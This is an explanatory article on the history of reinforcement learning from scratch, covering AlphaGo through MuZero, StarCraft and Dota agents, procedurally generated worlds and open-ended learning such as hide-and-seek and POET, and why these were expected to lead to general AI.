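# The decline of reinforcement learning from scratch as a route to general AI after GPT-3

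## What does it mean for an AI to learn from scratch?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. It learns from scratch, or *tabula rasa* (Latin for "blank slate"), when training starts from random behaviour and uses no examples from people. The best-known results came in 2017 from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, whose programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying human games. Until about 2020, many researchers expected general AI, roughly a system able to do most human intellectual work, to come from training agents like these in increasingly rich simulated worlds. Then the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a program trained to predict human-written text, and over the next few years language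 models like it became the main route.

### Learning noughts and crosses by self-play

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) illustrates most of the vocabulary. The *agent* is the program that chooses the moves. The *environment* is everything it acts on, here the board, the rules and the opponent. After each action the environment returns a new situation and a number, the *reward*. The programmer might set the reward at +1 when X wins, −1 when O wins, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. The agent's *policy* is the function that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each situation.

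A *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. In a game this small, it can be a table with a row for each of the few thousand possible positions, giving the expected result from X's point of view. The rows for finished games hold +1, −1 or 0, because the rules determine those results. The programmer sets all the others to 0 as a placeholder.

Now the program plays both sides. This is *self-play*, the training of an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. When it moves for X, it looks at the positions one move ahead and picks the one with the highest value; for O it picks the lowest. Every so often it moves at random instead, since otherwise it might never try a good move whose early estimate happened to be poor. After each move that was not random, it shifts the value of the position it left a little towards the value of the position it reached:

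V(before) ← V(before) + α [V(after) − V(before)]

Here α is the step size, say 0.1. Suppose X has a fork, a position in which it threatens two rows at once, and O can block only one of them and has no win of its own. At first, the positions after each of O's possible replies all have a value of 0. O plays one reply, X completes the open row, and the value of the position after that reply rises to 0.1. The next time the fork comes up, O picks a reply whose value is still 0 and loses again. Once every reply has reached 0.1, the value of the fork rises to 0.01 on the following visit. From then on, X steers towards the fork and O steers away from it. Nobody told the program about forks, and at every stage each side had an opponent of about its own strength. After enough games, the values come close to the results of best play, which for the empty board is a draw.

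Go has far too many positions to store in a table, so AlphaZero and its relatives use a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a position and outputs both a policy and a value. Because it generalises, it can evaluate positions that never came up in training.

In games that award points along the way, the value of a situation is the expected sum of all future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. DeepMind's program MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), used a discount factor of 0.997 for Atari video games, so a point some 230 steps away counted about half as much as an immediate one.

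An agent that always trains on the same level can do well by memorising it. The usual remedy is *procedural generation*, in which an algorithm produces the worlds or tasks, so the agent rarely meets the same one twice. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds built this way. A program laid ready-made terrain tiles on a rectangular grid, checked that they formed connected ground, and placed cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs on top.

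Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a stage called *pretraining*. The model reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The error is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. The model takes no actions and has no need to explore, because the text supplies the right answer at every step. Models trained this way on enough text also show *in-context learning*, the ability to adapt to a new task from what is in their input. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, such a model will often produce the fourth translation, although its parameters haven't changed.

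### Four meanings of "without human data"

The noughts-and-crosses program was not trained on any human games, but a person wrote the code that determines which squares are free, decided that three in a row was worth +1, and made the program look one move ahead. Whether it learned "without human data" depends on which of these contributions count as human data. Such claims can differ on at least four points.

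In the narrowest sense, an agent learns from scratch if it sees no *demonstrations*, meaning records of people doing the task. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not learn from scratch even in this sense. The versions before AlphaGo Zero first trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals, and also used a small number of hand-engineered features of the position (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). AlphaGo Zero skipped the human games and started from completely random play. So did AlphaZero, its more general successor, which was applied to three games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

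Human *text* should be listed separately because it covers nearly everything people do, not just the task being learned. The game programs used none. GPT-3 learned almost entirely from text, mostly web pages and books, which also contain many demonstrations, such as worked sums and translated sentences. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2025, is harder to classify. Its name echoes AlphaGo Zero, and during its RL stage it was given only problems and automatic checks of its answers, with no worked solutions by people. But the RL began from a model already pretrained on human text, so its initial parameters were far from random.

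A third sense concerns *rules and simulators* that people wrote. AlphaZero chooses its moves with the help of a search through possible continuations. As Schrittwieser and colleagues explain, that search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, to list the legal moves there, and to recognise when the game was over. MuZero replaced all three uses with a single model that a neural network learned from experience. The paper describes this as mastery "without any knowledge of the game rules", which is a fair description of the search. However, the environment still told MuZero which moves were legal at the real position on the board, though not at the imagined ones further down. MuZero also still practised in a simulator, ordinary software that enforced the rules and kept the score.

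The last sense is that no person chose the *goals*. Clean examples of this are hard to find, but XLand comes closest among the well-known systems. Its designers fixed a set of simple conditions, such as being near, being on, holding or seeing some object, player or floor, and the negations of these conditions. An algorithm could then combine them with "and" and "or" into a vast number of games. In hide and seek, for instance, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay out of the opponent's sight. No person had to write each game, but people chose the conditions from which the algorithm built them.

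| System | Human demonstrations | Human text | Human-written rules or simulator | Human-chosen goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes: expert games | No | Yes: the rules of Go | Yes: win |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | Yes: full rules, also inside the search | Yes: win |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | Partly: a learned model inside the search, but simulators to practise in | Yes: win, or score points |
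| XLand agents (2021) | No | No | Yes: a 3D world with simulated physics | Partly: an algorithm combined conditions that designers chose |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes: scattered through its text | Yes | No | Yes: predict the next token |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | None in the RL stage; some in the pretraining text | Yes: in pretraining | Yes: programs that check answers | Yes: correct answers in a set format |

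In RL, "from scratch" normally refers to the first two columns plus a random start. By that definition, AlphaZero, MuZero and the XLand agents learned from scratch and the other three did not. GPT-3 had the most human input of the six, but it was also the only one that needed no rules or simulator.

### Was AlphaZero a blank slate?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought the phrase *tabula rasa* claimed too much. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats the abilities of any agent, animal or machine, as a function of four things:

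cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

The letters stand for innate algorithms, innate formats for representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would set r and k to zero, keep a to some bare minimum such as a rule for adjusting weights after reward, and leave the rest to e. Marcus argues that DeepMind's Go programs came nowhere near this. (He groups AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero under the name "AlphaStar", which DeepMind later used for an unrelated program that plays StarCraft.)

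Marcus's list of built-in parts starts with Monte Carlo tree search, the procedure that explores possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. DeepMind's programmers wrote this procedure instead of having the system learn it. They also supplied the rules and the layout of the board. The network contained convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector at every point of the board, on the assumption that a shape means much the same wherever it occurs. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. DeepMind left this out for chess, where rotating or reflecting a position can change its meaning, and Marcus counts that choice as human knowledge built into the system.

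Marcus compares the Go programs with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari games, which was closer to a blank slate because it had no rules, no tree search and no game-specific representation beyond the screen, the score and the joystick. He supposes that the Atari system could not have learned top-level Go, and infers that the Go programs owed part of their strength to their extra structure. This is plausible, but he had no experiment to support it, only a suspicion that DeepMind had tried such a system on Go and not reported the failure.

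The reply to this criticism is that DeepMind claimed only to have done without human knowledge of how to *play*. The abstract of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero, rules out human data, guidance and domain knowledge beyond the rules of the game. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues list what they did supply: a network whose inputs and outputs matched the grid shape of the board, perfect knowledge of the rules (used in the search and to encode positions and moves), the typical number of legal moves (used to set the amount of random exploration), and a cap on the length of a game. The list includes nothing about which openings are sound or when a group of stones is safe. The two sides therefore mostly agree about what went into the program and disagree about what to call it, a disagreement encouraged by the phrase "without human knowledge"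 in the 2017 paper's title.

DeepMind's papers offer some evidence of how much the built-in parts mattered. AlphaZero dropped the rotations and reflections even for Go, and still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained with them for three days. When Silver and colleagues replaced the board-shaped encoding of chess and shogi moves with a flat list, the final result was almost the same and training was only slightly slower. MuZero then took the rules out of the search and still matched AlphaZero. These parts belong to what Marcus calls k and r, and they turned out to be dispensable. All these programs kept tree search and convolution, so the same can't be said of those. Marcus had also predicted that one system for both board games and Atari would probably need more innate machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero played both, but whether that refutes him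 depends on how one counts innate machinery, since it needed less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero but a more complex algorithm than the old Atari system.

Marcus seems to be right that the term "blank slate" does not fit a system with built-in tree search. But machine-learning researchers would call what he describes a *prior*, meaning whatever a learner already favours before it has any experience of the task. A prior can reflect the designers' understanding of a problem without containing any record of what people wrote, said or did. A program can therefore have strong priors but use no human data, as AlphaZero did.

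Marcus's more lasting point may be about how narrow the evidence was. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and Marcus notes that even a Go board of a different size might have required training all over again. In his view, success at Go, chess and shogi was evidence about two-player, zero-sum games with no chance or hidden information, and much weaker evidence about problems less like them.

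Human data is used to train a system, whereas a *human model* is something the finished system may contain. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term for models of human preferences learned from what people say, do or approve of, and for models that capture or imitate other aspects of human thought and behaviour. A network that predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome is a human model in this sense, but one that predicts only who will win a game of Go from a given position is not.

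## How did programs reach superhuman play without human games?

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind built four game-playing programs that relied less and less on people. AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games used to train AlphaGo, AlphaZero removed the tuning for a particular game, and MuZero (2019; published in *Nature* in 2020) searched without using the game's rules. Self-play was much older than these programs. Silver and colleagues mention Meep, a chess program that started with random weights, trained against itself and then beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games. But Meep evaluated positions using features its programmers wrote by hand. AlphaGo Zero and its successors learned their own features with a deep neural network, which they trained on the results of searches run at every move of their practice games.

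### What AlphaGo took from people

Chess programs had long relied on rules of thumb written by experts. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found any that worked for Go, so a program had to learn from game records or from self-play. AlphaGo used both. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network to predict the next move in 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play online. On positions held back from training, the network picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

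The team then improved this network through *self-play*, in which it played games against itself, and trained a second network, the value network, to predict the winners. During a match, the policy network narrowed AlphaGo's search to plausible moves. The value network evaluated the positions that the search reached, with help from *rollouts*, quick games in which a simpler policy played both sides to the end.

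AlphaGo already owed much of its strength to self-play, and human games gave it a sensible starting point. AlphaGo Zero had to find its first good moves without those games.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero's training method is almost the same as AlphaGo Zero's and a little simpler. Its single network, with parameters θ, turns a position s into a policy p and a value v:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The value ranges from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win) for the player whose turn it is. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are noise at first.

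Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree of positions already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position once, without rollouts. The program then adds this value to the running average of every move along the path, switching the sign for the opponent's moves.

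On the way down, the program always takes the move with the highest score. The rule, in the form that Schrittwieser and colleagues give for MuZero, is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N_total / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(a) is the probability the network gave the move before any search. N(a) counts the visits to that move, and N_total counts the visits to all moves from the position. The exploration constant c is 1.25. (The full formula lets c grow with the number of visits, but only by about 0.04 over 800 simulations.)

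Suppose a position has had 9 visits. Move A has a prior probability of 0.6, 8 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a prior of 0.3, 1 visit and a value of 0.05.

A: 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.35

B: 0.05 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/2 ≈ 0.61

The next simulation therefore explores B. Move A has the higher prior and value, but one visit is very little evidence against B. If two more visits to B also return 0.05, its score falls to about 0.36, just below A's, and the search stops choosing B for now.

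When the simulations are finished, the program converts the visit counts into a set of probabilities, π, and draws its move from them. It also mixes some random noise into the priors at the current position, so that the search sometimes examines moves the network would dismiss. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then supply the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game becomes a training example consisting of the position, the search probabilities and the final result. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

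l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the actual one, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The last term, weighted by a small constant k, discourages large parameters, which helps prevent the network from fitting chance patterns in the data. Suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but 25%, 70% and 5% of the search's visits went to them. The second term is then about 1.09, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The updated network plays the next games, where its better guesses make the search stronger, and the network then trains on the stronger search's results.

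This works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Search makes a large difference even after training. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but 3,055 when it simply played the network's most probable move. (Elo measures playing strength, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) In the earliest games, though, the search can get useful information only from positions in which somebody has already won. As with the fork in noughts and crosses, the program learns to judge positions near the end of the game first, and then earlier ones.

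### How much did leaving out the human games help?

Papers from both laboratories, especially DeepMind's, report using a great deal of practice and hardware. The table gives the main figures for the DeepMind programs that learned from scratch. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks. Where the table gives two chip counts, the larger group generated the practice games and the smaller one trained the network.

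| Program and game | Practice | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (3 days) | 4.9 million games | GPUs for training | Beat the version that defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (40 days) | 29 million games | GPUs for training | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games in 9 hours | 5,000 + 64 TPUs | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
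| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games in 12 hours | 5,000 + 64 TPUs | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games in 34 hours | 5,000 + 64 TPUs | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero, board games | 1 million training steps per game | 1,000 + 16 newer TPUs | Matched AlphaZero, and slightly exceeded it at Go |
| MuZero, Atari | 20 billion frames per game in 12 hours | 32 + 8 newer TPUs | Median of about 20 times the human score over 57 games |

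The most famous result, 100–0, is weak evidence about human data because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. The team measured the network's effect by training several designs on the same self-play games. Switching to a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero was about 1,450 points stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, so the network design may account for much of the difference.

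The same paper has two better comparisons. In one, the team trained AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict expert moves. This player was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Few people, though, would have expected imitation alone to surpass its teachers. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it combined human games and hand-made features with essentially the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero. It had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, but it lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. Human knowledge clearly wasn't needed to reach the top in Go and may have been a handicap, although the match can't separate the effect of the human games from that of the features.

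The computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that AIs based on RL "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise", in a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). That broad conclusion is fair for Go. AlphaGo Zero's games suggest that what it learned was partly different from what people know. It rediscovered standard corner sequences used by professionals and later favored variations they had not known. Yet it learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

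AlphaZero then removed the adjustments specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero's designers had tuned its search settings with an automatic procedure, and they let a new network take over the practice games only if it won 55% of its games against the old one. AlphaZero dropped this contest and used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the amount of exploration noise. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong, which is true of the method, though not of any single trained copy.

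AlphaZero also beat Stockfish, then a champion chess program, while searching surprisingly few positions. It examined 80,000 per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's tree search suited a neural network because it averages over many evaluations, so individual errors tend to cancel. Stockfish's alpha-beta search follows the best line for each side, so one badly misjudged position can decide the outcome. The 2017 match allowed one minute per move, so it was unclear whether the result would hold under other conditions. DeepMind's fuller study in 2018 also used a newer Stockfish and versions set up for world-championship play, as VentureBeat reported. In that study, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo.

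### MuZero's learned model

The learned model that stands in for the rules in MuZero's search consists of three functions, all parts of one trained network:

- The *representation function* h turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or Atari screens, into an internal state s⁰, which is just an array of numbers.
- The *dynamics function* g takes an internal state and an imagined action, and gives the immediate reward and the next internal state.
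- The *prediction function* f takes an internal state and gives a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

To plan, MuZero applies h once, then applies g and f to move through the tree. To train, it encodes a real situation from a recorded game, feeds in the five actions that followed, and compares its predictions at each step with what happened. The predicted reward should match the observed reward, and the policy should match the search probabilities at that step. The value should match the final result in a board game. In Atari, it should match the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those.

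Nothing in this procedure requires the internal state to resemble the board or the screen. At first sight that seems reckless, since a planner presumably has to know what will happen. But consider what the search does with the model. It chooses moves by their priors, visit counts and average values. It obtains those averages by adding up the rewards along the imagined path and the value at its end:

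G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

MuZero's model predicts only rewards, values and policies. If it gets these right for every sequence of actions, the search will reach the same decision as it would with a perfect simulator, whatever else the model leaves out, so a model of a racing game can ignore the clouds. *Value equivalence* means that the total reward along an imagined path equals the total reward along the real one. MuZero's use of this property came from earlier work on learned models.

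A learned model only approximates a perfect simulator, but in Go the errors hardly mattered. MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet its model performed about as well as a perfect simulator in searches a hundred times longer. In Atari, extra search helped much less and stopped helping after about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. The model was also deterministic, and the MuZero paper did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

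MuZero needed 20 billion frames of experience for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze needed only 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days, because it repeated the search on old recordings with the latest network. This gave it fresh training targets without new play, and its median score was still about seven times the human score.

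In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), EfficientZero, a modified MuZero, trained for only two hours of game time on each of 26 Atari games. It reached a median of 1.16 times the human score and a mean of 1.90 times. DQN, an older DeepMind system, had a higher mean (2.20) but a lower median (0.96) with 500 times as much data. EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the games, so it reached human level on average but not in every game. Still, the result shows that learning from scratch doesn't have to take years of play, at least when each task is as small as an Atari game.

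### StarCraft and Dota 2

In 2019 two projects applied RL to much larger video games. StarCraft II is a real-time game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Much of the opponent's activity is hidden, and a player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top "Grandmaster" level, above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it did not learn from scratch.

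Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate strong human players, using 971,000 replays of their games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. The remaining improvement came from 44 days of reinforcement learning, with 12 agents training at once on 32 TPUs each.

The team used replays to help with exploration. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them, it will lose more often, so training will discourage the attempt. To discover that aircraft can be better, it would have to make thousands of suitable decisions in a row, which random variation will almost never produce. The team therefore kept using human data after the imitation stage. During RL, agents received a penalty when their action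 probabilities moved away from the imitation policy, and sometimes a reward for following a strategy sampled from a human game, such as the order in which a player had put up buildings.

The team tested these uses of human data one by one in a simplified setting, with a single map, a single match-up and at most 10 billion training steps. The ratings below are on the paper's own Elo scale, where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" bot scores 418.

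| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None: RL from a random start | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was far weaker than the easiest opponent that comes with the game. By the paper's formula, the pure imitator would beat it in about 97% of games. In the table, a human starting point added only 84 points to what imitation had achieved, whereas the penalty for leaving human play added 380. AlphaStar seems to have needed human games less as a starting point than as a continuing guide to which strategies were worth practising. The experiment doesn't prove that StarCraft is impossible from scratch, since a longer run or a better method of exploration might have succeeded.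 It does show that even people who knew AlphaZero's method very well couldn't simply carry its success over to a larger game (David Silver led both projects).

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a contest between two teams of five "heroes", by self-play, starting from random play and using no human games. It beat a team of professionals and 99.4% of the online players it faced. Instead of replays, its designers gave it a hand-designed reward for intermediate achievements, such as earning gold or destroying a tower, as well as for winning, so it didn't have to discover by accident that gold is useful.

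Vinyals and colleagues list further concessions: simplified rules, a restricted choice of heroes, hard-coded routines for some parts of play, and no need to view the game through a movable camera as people do. Although they were describing a rival's system, these are factual differences in the set-up. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also credit part of their team with developing "surgery", a way to carry trained parameters over when the engineers changed the network or the game. OpenAI Five was from scratch in the usual sense of RL, but people had to tell it a good deal about what mattered in Dota. AlphaStar's basic reward was only the final result, but it needed examples of human play. In both systems, human knowledge helped with the long delay between an action and the win or loss it leads to.

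### The conditions that made self-play work

AlphaZero plays board games whose rules determine each result automatically and unambiguously, so its value network trains on correct answers from the first game. Few real tasks can be scored this way, but parts of mathematics can, and DeepMind later used related methods there in AlphaTensor and AlphaProof.

The simulator must also run many games quickly. A person who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000 of them, and AlphaZero played 240 times as many in nine hours. AlphaStar's trainers ran 16,000 StarCraft matches in parallel for each agent. A program that learns the rules for itself, as MuZero did, still needs a fast simulator to practise in, and neither a physical robot nor a conversation with a person can run thousands of times faster than real life.

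Self-play also gives an agent an opponent of equal skill. The agent wins about half its games however good or bad it is, so it can keep learning from the results which moves helped. This provides an automatic *curriculum*, a supply of tasks neither too easy nor too hard for the learner. It worked only partly in StarCraft, where strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. An agent that practises only against its latest copy can cycle through such strategies without improving. Vinyals and colleagues counted some 3 million of these cycles among the players in AlphaStar's training. To counter the problem, they set up a "league", in which the main agents also played against past versions, especially those they still lost to, and against "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses.

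A single-player game has no opponent. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb ladders and avoid hazards for some time before scoring any points. MuZero scored 0 after 20 billion frames of training, the same as a random player, while the human reference player scored about 4,750.

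## Why did researchers expect richer worlds to produce general intelligence?

An AlphaZero network trained on Go can only play Go. Researchers who hoped to reach general AI by the same route blamed its narrow world, where only good Go is rewarded. They reasoned that in a world where success sometimes takes navigation, sometimes tools and sometimes cooperation, the same kind of training should produce all of these skills. With an unlimited range of such worlds, memorising solutions would stop working, and the agent would have to become good at handling situations it had never met, which is close to what people mean by general intelligence.

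This approach needs a source of worlds, and agents must be able to apply what they learn in some worlds to others. The experiments of 2019 made much more progress on supplying worlds than on getting agents to transfer what they learned.

### The appeal to history and evolution

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on RL, gave the best-known reason for leaving as much as possible to learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will never get faster, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve performance. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years the general method overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton therefore wanted designers to build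 in only the methods a system needs to discover ideas about space, objects or other agents, rather than the ideas themselves.

This is an argument against hand-built knowledge, but it does not specify where the training data should come from. A program that predicts human text also improves with more computation, so the essay supports learning from scratch less directly than it may seem.

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, had a more specific proposal. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two routes to general AI. On the "manual" route, researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one by one (his partial list runs to dozens) and somebody then has to combine them, which he compares to the Apollo programme. On the other route, researchers write an AI-generating algorithm, which starts simple and learns everything else. Clune thought this route more likely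 to get there first, though with high uncertainty. It rests on three pillars:

- The algorithm searches for the *architecture* of the neural network, so that people don't have to design it.
- It also learns the *learning algorithm*. One way is to train a network with a memory on many different tasks until it becomes capable of in-context learning.
- It generates the *environments*, including their rewards and the order in which the agent meets them. Clune considered this the least studied of the three and probably the hardest.

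Clune's main evidence that such an algorithm could succeed is Darwinian evolution, a very simple process that produced the human mind without anyone giving it a definition of intelligence. This proves that success is possible, but only given a planet and billions of years. Clune grants that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", which others have since tried to estimate, and he leaves open whether a program could reproduce the important parts with a practical amount of computation.

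### Universe, and how many levels an agent needs

OpenAI's *Universe*, released in December 2016, used existing software as a source of varied worlds, giving agents access to games, websites and other applications. An agent saw the pixels on the screen and sent back keystrokes and mouse clicks through a remote desktop, so nobody had to modify the programs. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers* put the number of environments at a thousand. OpenAI hoped to train a single agent that could use its experience of some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. It said this would be "a major step towards general intelligence" in a launch post quoted in bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform*. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter (2016) that the effort spent on Universe showed that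 competition in AI was moving towards environments and computation, which would matter more than fixed datasets.

OpenAI later dropped Universe and pointed its users to Gym Retro, a library of old console games. Part of the trouble was probably that Universe's programs ran in real time, whereas AlphaZero had depended on playing millions of games in a few hours.

Console games were faster but had too few levels. When researchers split the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into a training set and a test set, agents struggled to generalise from the few they had trained on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, by a second OpenAI team (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), describes this problem and introduces Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with an almost endless supply of procedurally generated levels. The games run at thousands of steps per second on one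 processor core.

Procgen let researchers measure how much variety an agent needs. For each game, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps, and then tested them on unseen levels. Agents trained on small sets did much better on familiar levels than on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding more levels even raised scores on the training levels. The researchers attributed this to the mixture of levels acting as a curriculum.

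A second experiment imitated the usual way of training on Atari games. The agent always started at level 1, moved on when it succeeded and went back to the start when it failed. It became competent at the first several levels, but when the team put the levels in random order, the results showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

This is good evidence that variety produces generality within a game, but it doesn't show that training on many games produces an agent that can handle any game, because each agent was trained and tested on a single game. The result also made the supply problem look worse. If one simple game needs thousands of levels, nobody could build enough worlds for general intelligence by hand.

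### Opponents as a source of new problems

A group at DeepMind called this shortage the "problem problem". If a lone player puts black stones on an empty Go board to surround as much territory as possible, the best solution is to line the edge, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* to argue that other learners can supply the problems. Whenever one agent finds a better strategy, the others face a new task, and their solutions create another. The researchers call this sequence of challenges an *autocurriculum*. They think life on Earth solved its own problem problem in the same way. For instance, early photosynthesisers filled the air with the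 oxygen that later organisms came to depend on.

An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies without progress, as self-play did in StarCraft. Leibo and colleagues therefore claim only that competition and cooperation may produce ever harder problems.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment was the most striking case in favour of this expectation. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything. The agents got no reward for touching a box or a ramp, yet over several hundred million games they learned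 six strategies in succession.

| Strategy | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run away | Near the start |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | About 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the fort | About 380 million |
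| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

(The counts are approximate. Elsewhere the paper gives 132 million games for its standard model to reach the fourth strategy.)

The team had expected no new strategies to emerge after locked ramps. Surfing was possible because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't on the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could grip it and carry it along. This was a flaw in the physics, but it showed that the agents were finding strategies their designers hadn't thought of.

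It is less clear that the agents had learned anything of wider use. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks in the same kind of world, and compared them with agents that started from random parameters and agents that had trained on a reward for novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did best on three of the tasks, by a small margin. On another, building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than the agents with no experience, even though hiders had done something similar millions of times. The team thought the skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to reuse them. They also acknowledged that this world probably offered no strategies beyond the six the agents had found.

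### Generating the worlds as well

Clune had expected self-play to hit this kind of limit because the world stays the same however well the opponents play. No amount of practice at virtual football or Go will teach an agent to write poetry or do science. He proposed having the program invent the worlds instead, which he and colleagues at Uber had already tried on a small scale. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that evolves obstacle courses together with the two-legged walkers that have to cross them.

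A few numbers describe each course: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. Each walker is a network with only about 2,800 parameters. POET starts with one flat course and one random walker, then repeats three operations.

1. It makes altered copies of courses whose walkers already do well. It keeps a copy only if the current walkers find it neither too hard nor too easy, which here means a score between 50 and 300, and it gives priority to courses unlike those it has seen before.
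2. It trains each walker a little further on its own course.
3. It tries out walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker when another one does better.
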